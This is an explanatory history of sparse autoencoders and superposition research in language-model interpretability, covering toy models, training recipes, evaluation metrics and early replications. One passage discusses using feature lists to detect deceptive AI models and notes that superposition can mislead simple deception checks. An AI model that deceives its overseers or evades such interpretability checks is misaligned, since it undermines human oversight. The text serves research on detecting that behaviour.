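# The rise of sparse dictionary learning in language-model interpretability, 2023 and 2024

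## The problem in 2022: neurons that respond to many things

Sparse dictionary learning rewrites the internal state of a neural network as a sum of a few entries from a long, learned list. Researchers who study language models took it up in late 2022, at first on synthetic data, and by the end of 2024 they had applied it to commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Over those two years it became the main method of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out from a trained network's parameters what the network computes. The method was a response to one obstacle, which is that a single neuron often responds to many things.

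Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predict the next token. Nearly all of them are transformers. A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, and passes it through a stack of blocks that each read from the vector and add to it. Each block has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which consists of ordinary neurons, processes each token separately. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, applies a simple non-linear function to it, and adds its own fixed vector, scaled by the result, back to the stream. One such function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

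An activation is the list of numbers that a layer produces for one token. A layer with 512 neurons produces 512 numbers, which you can picture as a point in a 512-dimensional space. Most of what follows is about directions in that space. Activations change with every token, while the parameters, or weights, that produce them stay fixed once training ends.

In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, the Anthropic researcher Chris Olah (2023) explained the field's aim by comparing neural networks to software. A programmer writes source code, and a compiler turns it into a binary. Training a neural network produces parameters directly from an objective, without source code. The parameters correspond to the binary, and activations correspond to the state of the running program. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover something like source code. Olah suspected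 that for any interesting network this would be harder than reverse-engineering the Linux kernel.

Interpreting neurons and the weights between them had gone fairly well in image classifiers. The much-studied InceptionV1 has neurons that detect curves, floppy ears or cars, and its car neuron draws on neurons that detect windows in the upper part of the picture and wheels in the lower part. These connections can be read from the weights, but only because researchers already know what the window and wheel neurons detect. Without such labels, a weight between two neurons can't be interpreted.

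### Polysemantic neurons

Single-concept labels mostly fail for neurons in language models. For *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained a transformer with a single block and 512 MLP neurons. One of its neurons responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several things with no obvious connection. They knew of such neurons well before 2023. For example, one neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

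A large weight from the citations-and-Korean neuron to the output for some word could belong to a rule about Korean or to a rule about citations, and we can't tell which from the weight alone. Looking only at the texts on which a neuron fires hardest doesn't help much either. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that many language-model neurons seem to respond to one thing at their strongest activations but turn out, on further investigation, to respond to other things at lower strength.

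### Features as directions

If the neuron is the wrong unit, something else has to be the right one, and the leading candidate was a direction in activation space. A neuron is itself a direction, the one along its own axis, but a network need not use the axes. Under the linear representation hypothesis, each feature (some property of the input that the network keeps track of) has its own direction W, and an activation is the sum of the directions of whatever features are present, each scaled by its strength x:

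activation = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

The best-known evidence that models represent features as directions comes from word embeddings, which are vectors that represent words. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "king", minus the one for "man", plus the one for "woman", lands near "queen". There is also a decent theoretical reason to expect directions. Every neuron starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can detect a feature that lies along a direction in one step. Detecting a feature in a curved arrangement would take more than one layer.

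The label "linear representation hypothesis" caught on with *Toy Models*. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted two new papers that used it in 2022 and 149 in 2024. The evidence they collect is patchy. GloVe, a popular set of word embeddings, solved 75% of one set of king-and-queen analogies but under 30% of a larger set. They also distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. The weak version is hard to refute with any evidence, but the strong version looks false, since other groups have found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle.

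Much also depends on what researchers count as a feature. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a transformer that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers fitted to a model's activations with labelled examples. Probes trained to tell black stones from white were only 62–75% accurate, but probes trained to tell "my" stones from "your" stones were 99% accurate. Researchers had no firm definition of a feature, and this remained a problem for the whole research programme. Elhage and colleagues mostly meant a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, a definition they admitted was slightly circular. Olah told an audience in 2023 that he had no compelling definition to offer.

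### Superposition

The idea that networks represent features as directions does not by itself explain why neurons in MLP layers are polysemantic. The non-linear function in an MLP layer acts on each neuron separately, which should give features some tendency to align with individual neurons. The residual stream has no such preferred axes, so there is no reason to expect its individual coordinates to be meaningful. According to the superposition hypothesis, MLP neurons are polysemantic because a network can use many more features than it has neurons, so it stores them as overlapping directions.

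A space of 512 dimensions holds only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but if the angles can differ slightly from ninety degrees, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the dimension. A model can therefore represent more features than it has dimensions, but the features interfere with each other. When one is active, it also produces a little activity along every direction not quite perpendicular to its own.

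Interference between features that share storage is tolerable because features are sparse, meaning that most are absent from most tokens. In the smallest case, a network stores two features in one number, h = x₁ − x₂, and reads them back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If only one feature is present, both readings are exact. If both are present at full strength, h is zero and so are both readings. If each feature appears independently on one token in a hundred, about two tokens in a hundred contain exactly one of them and one in ten thousand contains both. The readings are then wrong on roughly one in two hundred of the tokens that contain either feature. If both features were present on every token, the readings would always be wrong.

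### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues, a group from Anthropic and Harvard that included Olah, wanted to show that ordinary training finds such arrangements without any prompting. They left language out of it. Their inputs were lists of n invented features, each of which was zero with probability S (the sparsity) and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A tiny network had to squeeze the list x into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then rebuild it:

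h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction the network gives to feature i, and b is a learned constant added to each output. Training minimised the squared difference between x and x′, weighting some features more heavily than others. Invented data has the advantage that the experimenters know the true features, which nobody does for a real model.

The simplest version has five features and two dimensions. When all five features are always on, the network gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and drops the other three, much as principal component analysis, the standard linear method of compression, would. At 80% sparsity it keeps four features as two opposed pairs, using the one-number trick from above twice, and drops the fifth. At 90% it keeps all five and arranges them as a pentagon. Runs with 20 features in 5 dimensions, and with 80 in 20,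 showed the same progression.

The ReLU turns out to be essential. Without it, the loss comes down to two terms:

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The first term shrinks when the network represents a feature, and the second grows when two directions overlap. In a purely linear network the second always wins, so storing more features than dimensions never pays. Adding the ReLU changes the overlap term, for inputs with a single feature fully on, to Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)². Directions that point away from each other now cost nothing, and a slightly negative b wipes out small positive overlaps as well. This is why opposed pairs appear first.

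The changes came in jumps. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the network settled at half a dimension per feature over a wide range of sparsity, and individual features clustered into triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance that some of this geometry was specific to the toy model. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) returns to the same model and describes a regime where, even though all features are equally important, some overlap while others are left out.

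In a further experiment, closer to a real MLP layer, 40 neurons had to compute the absolute values of 100 features. With dense inputs, each neuron represented a single feature, and with very sparse inputs, every neuron was highly polysemantic. At intermediate sparsity, the layer contained both single-feature and polysemantic neurons, as real networks do.

Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results with little trouble, though the Redwood group found that the boundaries between regimes looked quite different with other non-linear functions. The result is therefore solid for toy models. For real models, Elhage and colleagues could show only that the evidence was consistent with superposition. InceptionV1, for example, has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features are presumably more specific and therefore rarer. The superposition hypothesis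 predicts this pattern, but the pattern falls some way short of showing that superposition occurs in language models.

### Three ways out

One of the three solutions *Toy Models* proposed was to train models without superposition. This was easy in the toy model, where penalizing the size of the hidden activations (an L1 penalty) eliminated superposition but raised the loss. The increase could be large in a language model, because much of what it learns comes up rarely. Elhage and colleagues noted that language models had learned about several of the paper's coauthors, though their names presumably made up less than one token in a million. Giving each such person a neuron would be very wasteful. Anthropic later dropped this approach after finding that neurons could stay polysemantic even without superposition.

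The opposite approach leaves the model alone and looks for the directions afterwards. It collects activations and finds a set of directions, more numerous than the neurons, such that a few of them can be combined to rebuild each activation. This can't hurt the model's performance. But nobody knows in advance how many directions to look for, and Elhage and colleagues expected the computation to be enormous, since it would start from a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens and perhaps factor it into something a thousand times larger. The remaining option was to combine the two approaches by training a model to have less superposition and then decoding what is left.

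They thought all three looked very difficult for serious models. The second became popular, and it already had a long history under the names sparse coding and dictionary learning.

### An older idea

In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), the Cornell psychologists Bruno Olshausen and David Field asked why certain cells in the visual cortex respond to small, oriented patches of an image. They trained an algorithm to encode natural images with only a few units active at a time, and the units it learned resembled those cells. Their *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) examined the case in which the code has more elements than the input has effective dimensions. Interpretability researchers reverse the role of the neurons, which are usually the sparse code in neuroscience but here are the mixed signal to be decoded.

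Signal processing supplied algorithms, such as k-SVD, that alternate between estimating which dictionary entries are in use and improving those entries. Researchers applied related ideas to language before they applied them to transformers. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues proposed that the embedding of a word with several senses is a sum of vectors, one for each sense. This was the earliest mention of superposition in neural networks that Elhage and colleagues knew of.

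Even with a finished dictionary of, say, 4,096 directions in a space of 512 dimensions, it is hard to work out which directions make up an activation. Each activation gives 512 equations for 4,096 unknown strengths, and such a system has infinitely many solutions if it has any. Only the assumption that few strengths are non-zero narrows the choice, and it doesn't determine which ones. Ten active directions out of 4,096 allow more than 10²⁹ combinations. Finding the sparsest solution is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

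Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse values from a small number of measurements, suggests that 512 neurons could well carry enough information. Recovering k non-zero values among n takes on the order of k log(n/k) measurements, which for ten among 4,096 is about 60, up to a constant factor. Practical methods solve an easier, approximate problem or pick directions greedily, one at a time. But once too many features are active together, several different combinations fit the same activation. Dictionary learning has the same difficulties and must also find the directions themselves. The sparse autoencoder reduces the computation by using a single trained layer to approximate the search for active directions.

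### Why superposition mattered so much

Elhage and colleagues wanted a way to show that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive or manipulate people, but they saw no established method. Their most promising idea was to list every feature in the model, since a complete list would let researchers make claims about everything the model computes, including dangers nobody had thought to look for. In a network without superposition, the neurons are that list, but in a network with superposition, researchers must first recover the directions that represent the features.

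"Toy Models of Superposition" argues that a list of a model's features would not be enough by itself to rule out deceptive behavior. A model that represents the world will have features for deception, just as it has features for cats, so the useful claim would be that those features play no part in particular circuits. Supporting that claim still requires identifying the features. Superposition also makes simpler checks less reliable. One could test whether a model's activation points in the same direction as activations from known cases of deception, but unrelated features overlap under superposition, so the comparison can mislead.

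In February 2023, Olah said the field's value for safety would "rise or fall" on the question of superposition. Until researchers worked out its structure, he said, unknown behaviour could always appear suddenly.

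## How a sparse autoencoder is trained, read and scored

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that learns a dictionary of directions and a fast way to find which of them make up a given activation. An ordinary autoencoder copies its input to its output through a narrow middle layer, which forces it to find a compressed code. An SAE's middle layer is usually wider than its input, and a training penalty constrains it by keeping most of its units at zero.

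Researchers use the word "feature" both for these units and for the properties a language model represents, but the two need not match. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) uses the word only for what the autoencoder has learned, and adds that a learned feature may not be interpretable. From here on, "feature" means a learned unit, and "true feature" means a property that the language model itself represents, whether or not any dictionary finds it.

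### The 2023 recipe

Researchers first pick one place in the trained language model, such as the MLP layer of a particular block, run the model on a large body of text and save the activation at each token. Bricken and colleagues took 250 tokens from each of 40 million passages in the Pile, a public text collection. They shuffled the activations so that every training batch mixed many passages, and trained on about 8 billion of them, using each only once. They thought more data made features sharper, though this was a subjective judgement. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained on 5 to 50 million activations, and each run took under an hour on one graphics processor.

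Write x for one activation. The autoencoder turns it into a list f of strengths, one per feature, and then into a reconstruction x′:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x′ = Df + b

E and D are tables of weights (the encoder and the decoder), b and c are lists of constants, and training adjusts all four. For each feature, the encoder takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, adds a constant from c and applies the ReLU. Column i of D is the direction dᵢ of feature i, so the decoder computes a weighted sum of directions:

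x′ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The constant b stands for a typical activation, and the features describe how each activation differs from it. With 512 neurons and 4,096 features, E and D each hold about 2.1 million numbers.

Training lowers this loss, averaged over all the activations:

loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The reconstruction error is the squared distance between x and x′. The L1 penalty is the sum of the strengths multiplied by a weight λ that the researchers choose. The researchers want a small L0, the average number of features active on a token. But L0 doesn't change when a strength drops from 0.5 to 0.4, so a training method that works by small adjustments can't use it as a guide. The sum of the strengths does change, and it keeps falling as a strength shrinks to zero.

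The directions must also keep a length of 1. Otherwise training could double the length of every direction and halve every strength, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged and halve the penalty. Values of λ from different papers aren't directly comparable, because Cunningham and colleagues sum the squared errors over an activation's entries, while Bricken and colleagues average them. For a 512-neuron layer, Anthropic's λ of 0.004 is equivalent to about 2 when the errors are summed.

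A single encoder layer is a crude way to find the active features. Bricken and colleagues chose it after trying several classical dictionary-learning algorithms, partly because it scales to billions of examples. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the language model itself can't access. The encoder should avoid this problem because it works much like one of the model's own MLP layers.

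### An example by hand

An example with three features in two dimensions shows how the method works and where it fails. The feature directions d₁, d₂ and d₃ are unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two different directions is −½, and the dot product of a direction with itself is 1. The constants are zero and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, so fᵢ = ReLU(dᵢ·x).

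Suppose only feature 1 is present, at strength 2, so x = 2d₁. The three weighted sums are 2, −1 and −1. The ReLU sets the negative sums to zero, so the strengths are (2, 0, 0) and the reconstruction is exact.

The three arrows add up to zero, so strengths of (3, 1, 1) would also rebuild 2d₁ exactly. The L1 penalty rules this out because these strengths sum to 5, while (2, 0, 0) sums to 2.

Suppose features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, so x = d₁ + d₂. The weighted sums for these two features are 1 − ½ = ½ each, and the sum for feature 3 is −1. The encoder therefore outputs strengths of (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the reconstruction is half of x, with a squared error of 0.25. Strengths of (1, 1, 0) would reconstruct x exactly, but this encoder can't produce them because each feature lowers the other's weighted sum by ½.

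Separate encoder weights help only partly. We could tilt the encoder weights for feature 1 until they are perpendicular to d₂, tilt those for feature 2 until they are perpendicular to d₁, and rescale both. The encoder would then read d₁ + d₂ correctly and still read each feature correctly when it is active alone. But the squared error on each of the other two pairs would rise from 0.25 to 0.75. With more dimensions, features can interfere with each other less, but the method still depends on only a few being active at a time.

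Cunningham and colleagues tied the encoder weights to the decoder weights, as in this example. That halves the memory and gives each feature a single, unambiguous direction. Tying the weights did no harm on the residual stream but some on MLP layers. Bricken and colleagues let the two sets of weights differ, and found that features with similar directions had encoder weights tilted away from each other.

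The penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate feature strengths, which researchers call shrinkage. With λ = 0.2, a strength of s for the input 2d₁ gives a loss of (2 − s)² + 0.2s. The exact answer, s = 2, has a loss of 0.40, while s = 1.9 has the lowest possible loss, 0.39. The encoder can produce 1.9 by setting its constant to −0.1. The gap is λ/2 whatever the true strength, so weak features lose the largest share of their strength. A feature at 0.2 loses half its strength, and one below 0.1 disappears. The derivation in the 2024 forum post *Fixing Feature Suppression in SAEs* likewise gives a constant reduction in strength and a threshold below which features disappear.

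Rajamanoharan and colleagues trace shrinkage to the encoder's two tasks, detecting which features are active and estimating how strong they are. Only detection needs a sparsity penalty. Several 2024 training methods separate the two tasks or replace the L1 penalty.

### Dead features

Some features stop firing during training. When a feature's strength is zero on an input, small changes to its weights don't affect the loss on that input, so the input provides no gradient for updating them. Researchers call a feature dead if it is zero on every input. A dead feature is unlikely to recover, and it takes up space in the dictionary without contributing anything.

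Bricken and colleagues resampled dead features, which they identified as those that hadn't fired in the previous 12,500 steps, or about 100 million activations. They did this four times early in a run of a million steps. Each time, they measured the autoencoder's loss on 819,200 random activations and drew one for each dead feature, with probability proportional to the square of the loss, which strongly favored activations the autoencoder reconstructed badly. They rescaled the chosen activation to length 1 and used it as the feature's new direction. They used a smaller copy, a fifth of the average length of the live features' encoder weights, as the feature's encoder weights. The revived feature therefore fired weakly at first, which limited the disturbance to the rest of the dictionary. Even so, the loss jumped after each resampling, and resampling too often made training diverge.

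In the 4,096-feature dictionary that the group studied most, 168 features were still dead on a sample of 100 million tokens. Another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million, and features that rare were almost never interpretable. When Neel Nanda replicated the work on another one-layer model, he found no dead features, but more than half of his features fired on fewer than one token in ten thousand, and nearly all of these had the same encoder direction. Counting only dead features therefore understates how much of a dictionary is wasted.

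### Reading a feature

Training produces a direction for each feature but no label, so researchers find out what a feature responds to by running the model and the encoder on a lot of text and looking at where the feature fires. Cunningham and colleagues found one that fires mostly on apostrophes, and more weakly on other punctuation. Two others fire on apostrophes in particular contexts, such as "I'll" for one and "don't" for the other. Looking only at the strongest examples can mislead, as it can with neurons, so Bricken and colleagues divided the range from zero to a feature's maximum activation into eleven equal intervals and sampled examples from each.

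A feature also affects the model's predictions by raising or lowering logits, the scores the model gives each possible next token before converting them to probabilities. In a transformer with a single block, multiplying the feature's direction by the weights between the MLP layer and the output approximates its effect on each logit well. In deeper models, later blocks process the feature further, so the product captures only its direct effect on the logits.

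Removing a feature gives a more reliable answer about what it does. Researchers subtract the feature's direction, scaled by its strength, from the activation. They then run the rest of the model and compare its predictions with the original ones. When Cunningham and colleagues removed their apostrophe feature, the token whose logit fell most was "s", which often follows an apostrophe. Researchers can also clamp a feature, fixing it at a chosen value while the model writes. Bricken and colleagues prompted their one-layer model with the numbers from 1 to 10 and held a feature for Arabic script at its highest observed value. In experiments of this kind, the generated text matched their interpretation of the feature.

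A sparse autoencoder is trained only on the model's activations, not on what the model goes on to predict, so a feature could reflect a pattern in the text that the model does not use. If removing the feature changes the predictions in a sensible way, the model is using it.

For some features, the effect on the model's output is the only clue to their meaning. In a July 2024 post, the research group EleutherAI described a feature that fired on function words and punctuation marks with nothing obvious in common. It raised the logits of "her", "she" and "herself" the most.

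### Descriptions by language model

Nobody can read tens of thousands of features by hand. In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI published a way to automate the work in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They applied it to neurons because sparse autoencoders had not yet caught on. Researchers now call this kind of method automated interpretability.

The group studied GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. For each neuron, they took the 20 texts out of 50,000 that activated the neuron most strongly. GPT-4 received examples of the neuron's activation on each token and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. Using only that description, GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activation on each token of other text, a step the group called simulation. The score is the correlation between the simulated and real activations, so it is 1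 when they rise and fall together and near 0 when the description does not help predict them.

*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes a stricter test, which replaces the neuron's activations inside the model with the simulated ones and measures how much the predictions change. This took a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly relied on the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons covered had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, and that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly.

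Both 2023 autoencoder papers adapted the procedure. In Cunningham and colleagues' version, GPT-4 describes a feature from five strongly activating passages of 64 tokens, and the cheaper GPT-3.5 simulates the feature on five other strongly activating passages and five random ones. A feature that GPT-4 described as firing on the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, while one with the vague description "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. Bricken and colleagues used Claude, took examples from the whole range of activation strengths, and added a separate test of whether the description predicts which tokens a feature makes more likely.

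These scores depend heavily on the choice of passages. Most features fire so rarely that a few hundred random tokens contain little or no activity. Adding passages where the feature fires strongly solves that problem, but much of the score then reflects the simulator's ability to tell strong activity from none. If the score is corrected for how rare the feature is, a simulator that predicts zero almost everywhere is nearly always right.

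A description can also be too broad and still score well. EleutherAI's example is a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". If the description mentions only "stop", the simulator marks every "stop", including all the real cases, and can still achieve a high correlation. EleutherAI also tested cheaper methods, such as asking a model which whole passages activate a feature. It estimated that describing and scoring 1.5 million features would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Scores from the cheaper methods had a correlation of 0.61 with simulation scores.

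*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited the OpenAI descriptions of the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 had rated as well explained. Even these descriptions had high error rates as predictions of when the neuron fires, and little or no causal efficacy.

### What the scores can't show

L0 is the easiest score to interpret, since a reader can follow 20 active features on a token more easily than 300. It doesn't measure quality on its own, because a dictionary whose features never fire has an L0 of zero. Researchers therefore plot L0 against some measure of accuracy. When Cunningham and colleagues varied the penalty weight, L0 and accuracy traded off smoothly, with no bend in the curve to suggest a correct number of active features. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to decompose activations.

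Reconstruction error measures how much of the activation the dictionary misses. It gives equal weight to misses of the same size, even if one falls along a direction that later layers ignore and another along a direction they rely on. Loss recovered corrects for this by measuring the effect on predictions. Researchers replace the activation with its reconstruction, let the model continue and compute

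loss recovered = 1 − (loss with reconstruction − normal loss) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

where "with zeros" means that they set the whole activation to zero. If the normal loss is 3.0, the loss with zeros 4.0 and the loss with the reconstruction 3.2, loss recovered is 80%.

This percentage depends on how badly the model does without the layer. Cunningham and colleagues reported that using one dictionary's reconstruction of the residual stream in Pythia-70M, a small open model, raised its perplexity (e to the power of the loss) from 25 to 40, so the loss rose by 0.47. If setting the residual stream to zero left the model guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens, the loss would be 10.8, and this dictionary would score 94% even though it makes the predictions much worse. Bricken and colleagues considered their own percentages overestimates for the same reason.

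In principle, one could combine loss recovered with the description score by replacing every feature's activations with those simulated from its description and measuring the loss. This would test how much of the layer the descriptions explain. Bricken and colleagues estimated that running this test with 100,000 features on a single 4,096-token text would cost between $12,500 and $25,000.

None of these scores compares a feature with a true feature, because nobody has a list of true features for a real language model. A dictionary can even score better by learning a feature the model doesn't have. Suppose a model has one true feature for the word "the" and another for physics text, with perpendicular directions, and both have strength 1 on every "the" in a physics article. A dictionary with the same two features rebuilds the activation exactly, at an L0 of 2 and a sum of strengths of 2. A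 third feature pointing halfway between them rebuilds it exactly by itself, at an L0 of 1 and a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Adding this feature lowers the training loss and L0 and leaves loss recovered unchanged. The feature is also easy to describe, as "the word 'the' in physics".

In one of their dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found more than a hundred features for "the" in different contexts. They acknowledged that the L1 penalty might be partly responsible, but thought the model probably does treat some of these combinations of word and context as units, since the words that follow "the" in a physics article are quite specific.

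A high description score doesn't by itself show that the model uses a feature. Bills and colleagues started from random directions in one layer of GPT-2 XL, adjusted them to fit their descriptions better, and reached an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained an autoencoder on a copy of their transformer whose weights had been shuffled, so it no longer computed anything useful. The resulting features had a higher median description score than those from the real model, because many of them fired on one particular token wherever it appeared. The separate test of which tokens a feature promotes did distinguish the two models, with results at chance for the shuffled one.

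On synthetic data, researchers can check a dictionary against the true features, and Bricken and colleagues called such tests crucial to their early progress. For real models, they looked for a single measure of quality but found none satisfactory. One candidate was the total information needed to describe the dictionary and the data, but dictionaries with hundreds of active features per token could do better on it than much sparser ones. They trusted no metric more than human judgement, which in their study came from one co-author who scored 162 features and neurons by hand without knowing which were which.

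## Who arrived at the method, December 2022 to October 2023

Researchers had applied dictionary learning to the vectors inside language models for years before superposition gave them a new reason to. The early work decomposed word embeddings. Faruqui and colleagues and Arora and colleagues used sparse coding, and Subramanian and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, as Bricken and colleagues acknowledged in 2023.

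Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, moved from word embeddings to transformers. Their co-authors included Bruno Olshausen, whose 1996 work on the visual cortex had popularised sparse coding, and Yann LeCun, then at Facebook. They took the output of every layer of BERT, a 12-layer language model, and learned a single dictionary for all the layers. They reasoned that each block adds to what earlier blocks have written, so a direction that appears early should persist into later layers. They estimated the strength of each direction in each activation with FISTA, an algorithm that refines its estimate over many steps.

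One of their directions shows how BERT separates the senses of "left" across its layers. At the lowest layer, the examples that activated it most strongly mixed several senses, such as the left hand and the people who left. By layer 4, they all used "left" as a verb. Yun and colleagues then used only the strength of this activation to predict whether "left" was a verb in a corpus with hand-labeled parts of speech. They got an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 96.5%, against 96.3% for a copy of BERT fine-tuned to tag parts of speech. This test covered one word and one chosen direction, so it is weak evidence about the rest of the dictionary. Other directions responded to strings of adjectives, or to a measurement followed by its conversion in brackets.

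Yun and colleagues wanted a visualisation tool. They noticed that BERT's individual coordinates weren't meaningful, but the "superposition" in their subtitle only means a weighted sum. Bricken and colleagues later described Yun's dictionary as undercomplete, meaning that it had too few directions to cover the space, although Yun's paper had described it as typically having more directions than dimensions.

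### Conjecture's toy data

In mid-December 2022, three months after *Toy Models of Superposition*, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted Conjecture's interim research report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. Conjecture was an AI safety start-up with a policy of publishing rough results quickly, and the three researchers warned readers that the report was unpolished.

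They began with invented data, using 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space as the true features. Each artificial activation was a sum of about five of these features, with strengths between 0 and 1, and some features appeared more often than others. They then trained an autoencoder with an L1 penalty and 512 learned features on these activations.

Since they knew the true features, they could check directly whether the autoencoder had found them. For each true feature, they computed its cosine similarity with every learned direction (1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular) and kept the highest value. The average of these highest values is the mean max cosine similarity, or MMCS:

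MMCS = average over true features g of [ maximum over learned directions d of cos(d, g) ]

The measure has to take the maximum because an autoencoder can learn the features in any order. In this space, 512 random directions would score about 0.2, and a perfect dictionary scores 1. But the measure counts only the best match to each true feature and ignores every other learned direction, so a dictionary with all 512 features and 3,000 false ones would still score 1. Conjecture acknowledged that the measure missed redundant copies.

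The autoencoder recovered the true features almost completely for penalty weights from about 0.03 to 0.3 and dictionaries one to eight times the size of the true set. This mildly surprised the researchers, who had thought the autoencoder might rebuild the data well using the wrong directions. A couple of others they had talked to hadn't been sure either. The autoencoder did use the wrong directions when the penalty was too weak, even though it rebuilt the data well. The researchers' main message was that nobody needed an elaborate sparse coding algorithm, at least for toy data.

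The toy data was easier than it looked. The team had tried to make some features tend to occur together, but a reader pointed out in the comments that they had only correlated the features' probabilities. Once those probabilities were fixed, the features occurred independently. The team agreed, and also noted that the data had only two features per dimension, which might be fewer than in a real model.

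Conjecture also made a mistake in the loss by dividing the L1 penalty by the number of features in the dictionary, so doubling the dictionary halved the penalty on each unit of activation. The team then reported, as a complication, that larger dictionaries needed larger penalty weights, though the division alone would explain much of that effect. A commenter suspected a problem like this, and the team defended the choice as practical. Sharkey later called it "pretty silly" and credited Logan Smith, who had joined the follow-up work, with spotting the problem.

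### Choosing settings without the answers

Conjecture looked for ways to recognize a good dictionary in real language models, where the true features are unknown. They tried three, checking each against the toy data first.

Dead features were the simplest guide to dictionary size. On toy data, they almost never appeared while the dictionary was no larger than the true set of features, and they began to appear when the dictionary or the sparsity penalty became too large. The largest dictionary without dead features should therefore be about the right size.

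The team also tracked the two parts of the loss, the reconstruction error and the sum of strengths. As they raised the penalty weight, each stayed roughly flat over some range, and then the error jumped. Recovery was good where the flat ranges overlapped. They called this pattern loss stickiness.

Their last method compared dictionaries of different sizes, on the idea that any two that have found the true features must agree. A dictionary that is too small has to merge features or leave some out, and one that is too large has extra directions that match nothing in dictionaries of similar size. So the team computed MMCS between each dictionary and the larger ones, treating the smaller as the ground truth. On toy data the score peaked at the correct size.

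They then trained autoencoders on a six-layer transformer with 31 million parameters and 1,024 neurons in each MLP layer, but none of the three signs was conclusive. Even the largest dictionaries had no dead features, the loss had no obvious peak, and dictionaries of different sizes often learned quite different features. If the lack of dead features meant that the dictionaries were still too small, the model would have had more than 100,000 features in a residual stream of 256 dimensions.

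Conjecture called this very weak evidence, but reasoned that if it held, extracting the features of a large model might cost more than training the model. It ended the report leaning towards models built without superposition. Sharkey later regretted publishing the 100,000 figure because he thought many readers had made too much of it despite the caveats.

### The spring update and the replications

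The number didn't hold up for long. At the end of April 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge released slides, *Minor sparse coding update*, on work they had done mostly in January and February. They had made the toy data harder, with eight true features per dimension, and the language model much smaller, with a residual stream of 16 dimensions and 64 neurons per MLP layer. The plots for the toy data and the language model now looked far more alike. They suspected that the earlier mismatch came from stopping autoencoder training much too soon.

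Sharkey and colleagues estimated, very tentatively, that one layer of the tiny model had between 512 and 1,024 features, about 600 of them easy to label. One fired on the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr", and another on the 9 in twentieth-century dates. But of the 31 features sampled in the slides, they marked six as polysemantic or possibly so, and others paired things with no clear connection, such as "parking" with the token "Im".

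Hoagy Cunningham, Logan Smith and Robert Huben then partially replicated the work. Forum posts followed on 2 June, about the toy data, and on 16 June, about small transformers. They released their code because Conjecture's was proprietary, and Sharkey answered their questions. Adam Shai had also replicated the toy result by then, as had Trenton Bricken at Anthropic.

The replications led to new research within weeks. Smith trained an autoencoder on one MLP layer of a six-layer model and found features including one for dollar signs in LaTeX equations. He then moved to the model's residual stream. On 17 July, Cunningham reported that features scored better than neurons and other alternatives under the procedure OpenAI had published in May, in which GPT-4 describes each one. By then most of what went into the September paper was already on the forum.

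### The Pythia paper

Cunningham and four co-authors posted their preprint on 15 September 2023. The co-authors were Aidan Ewart, Smith (under the name Logan Riggs), Huben and Sharkey, who supervised the project. They worked mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, which have 512 and 1,024 dimensions.

They wanted to know whether an autoencoder's features are easier to describe than directions found by cheaper means. At each layer of Pythia-70M they took 150 features and compared their average description score with four alternatives:

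- the individual coordinates of the activation
- random directions
- principal component analysis (PCA)
- independent component analysis (ICA), which picks directions along which the values look least like a bell curve

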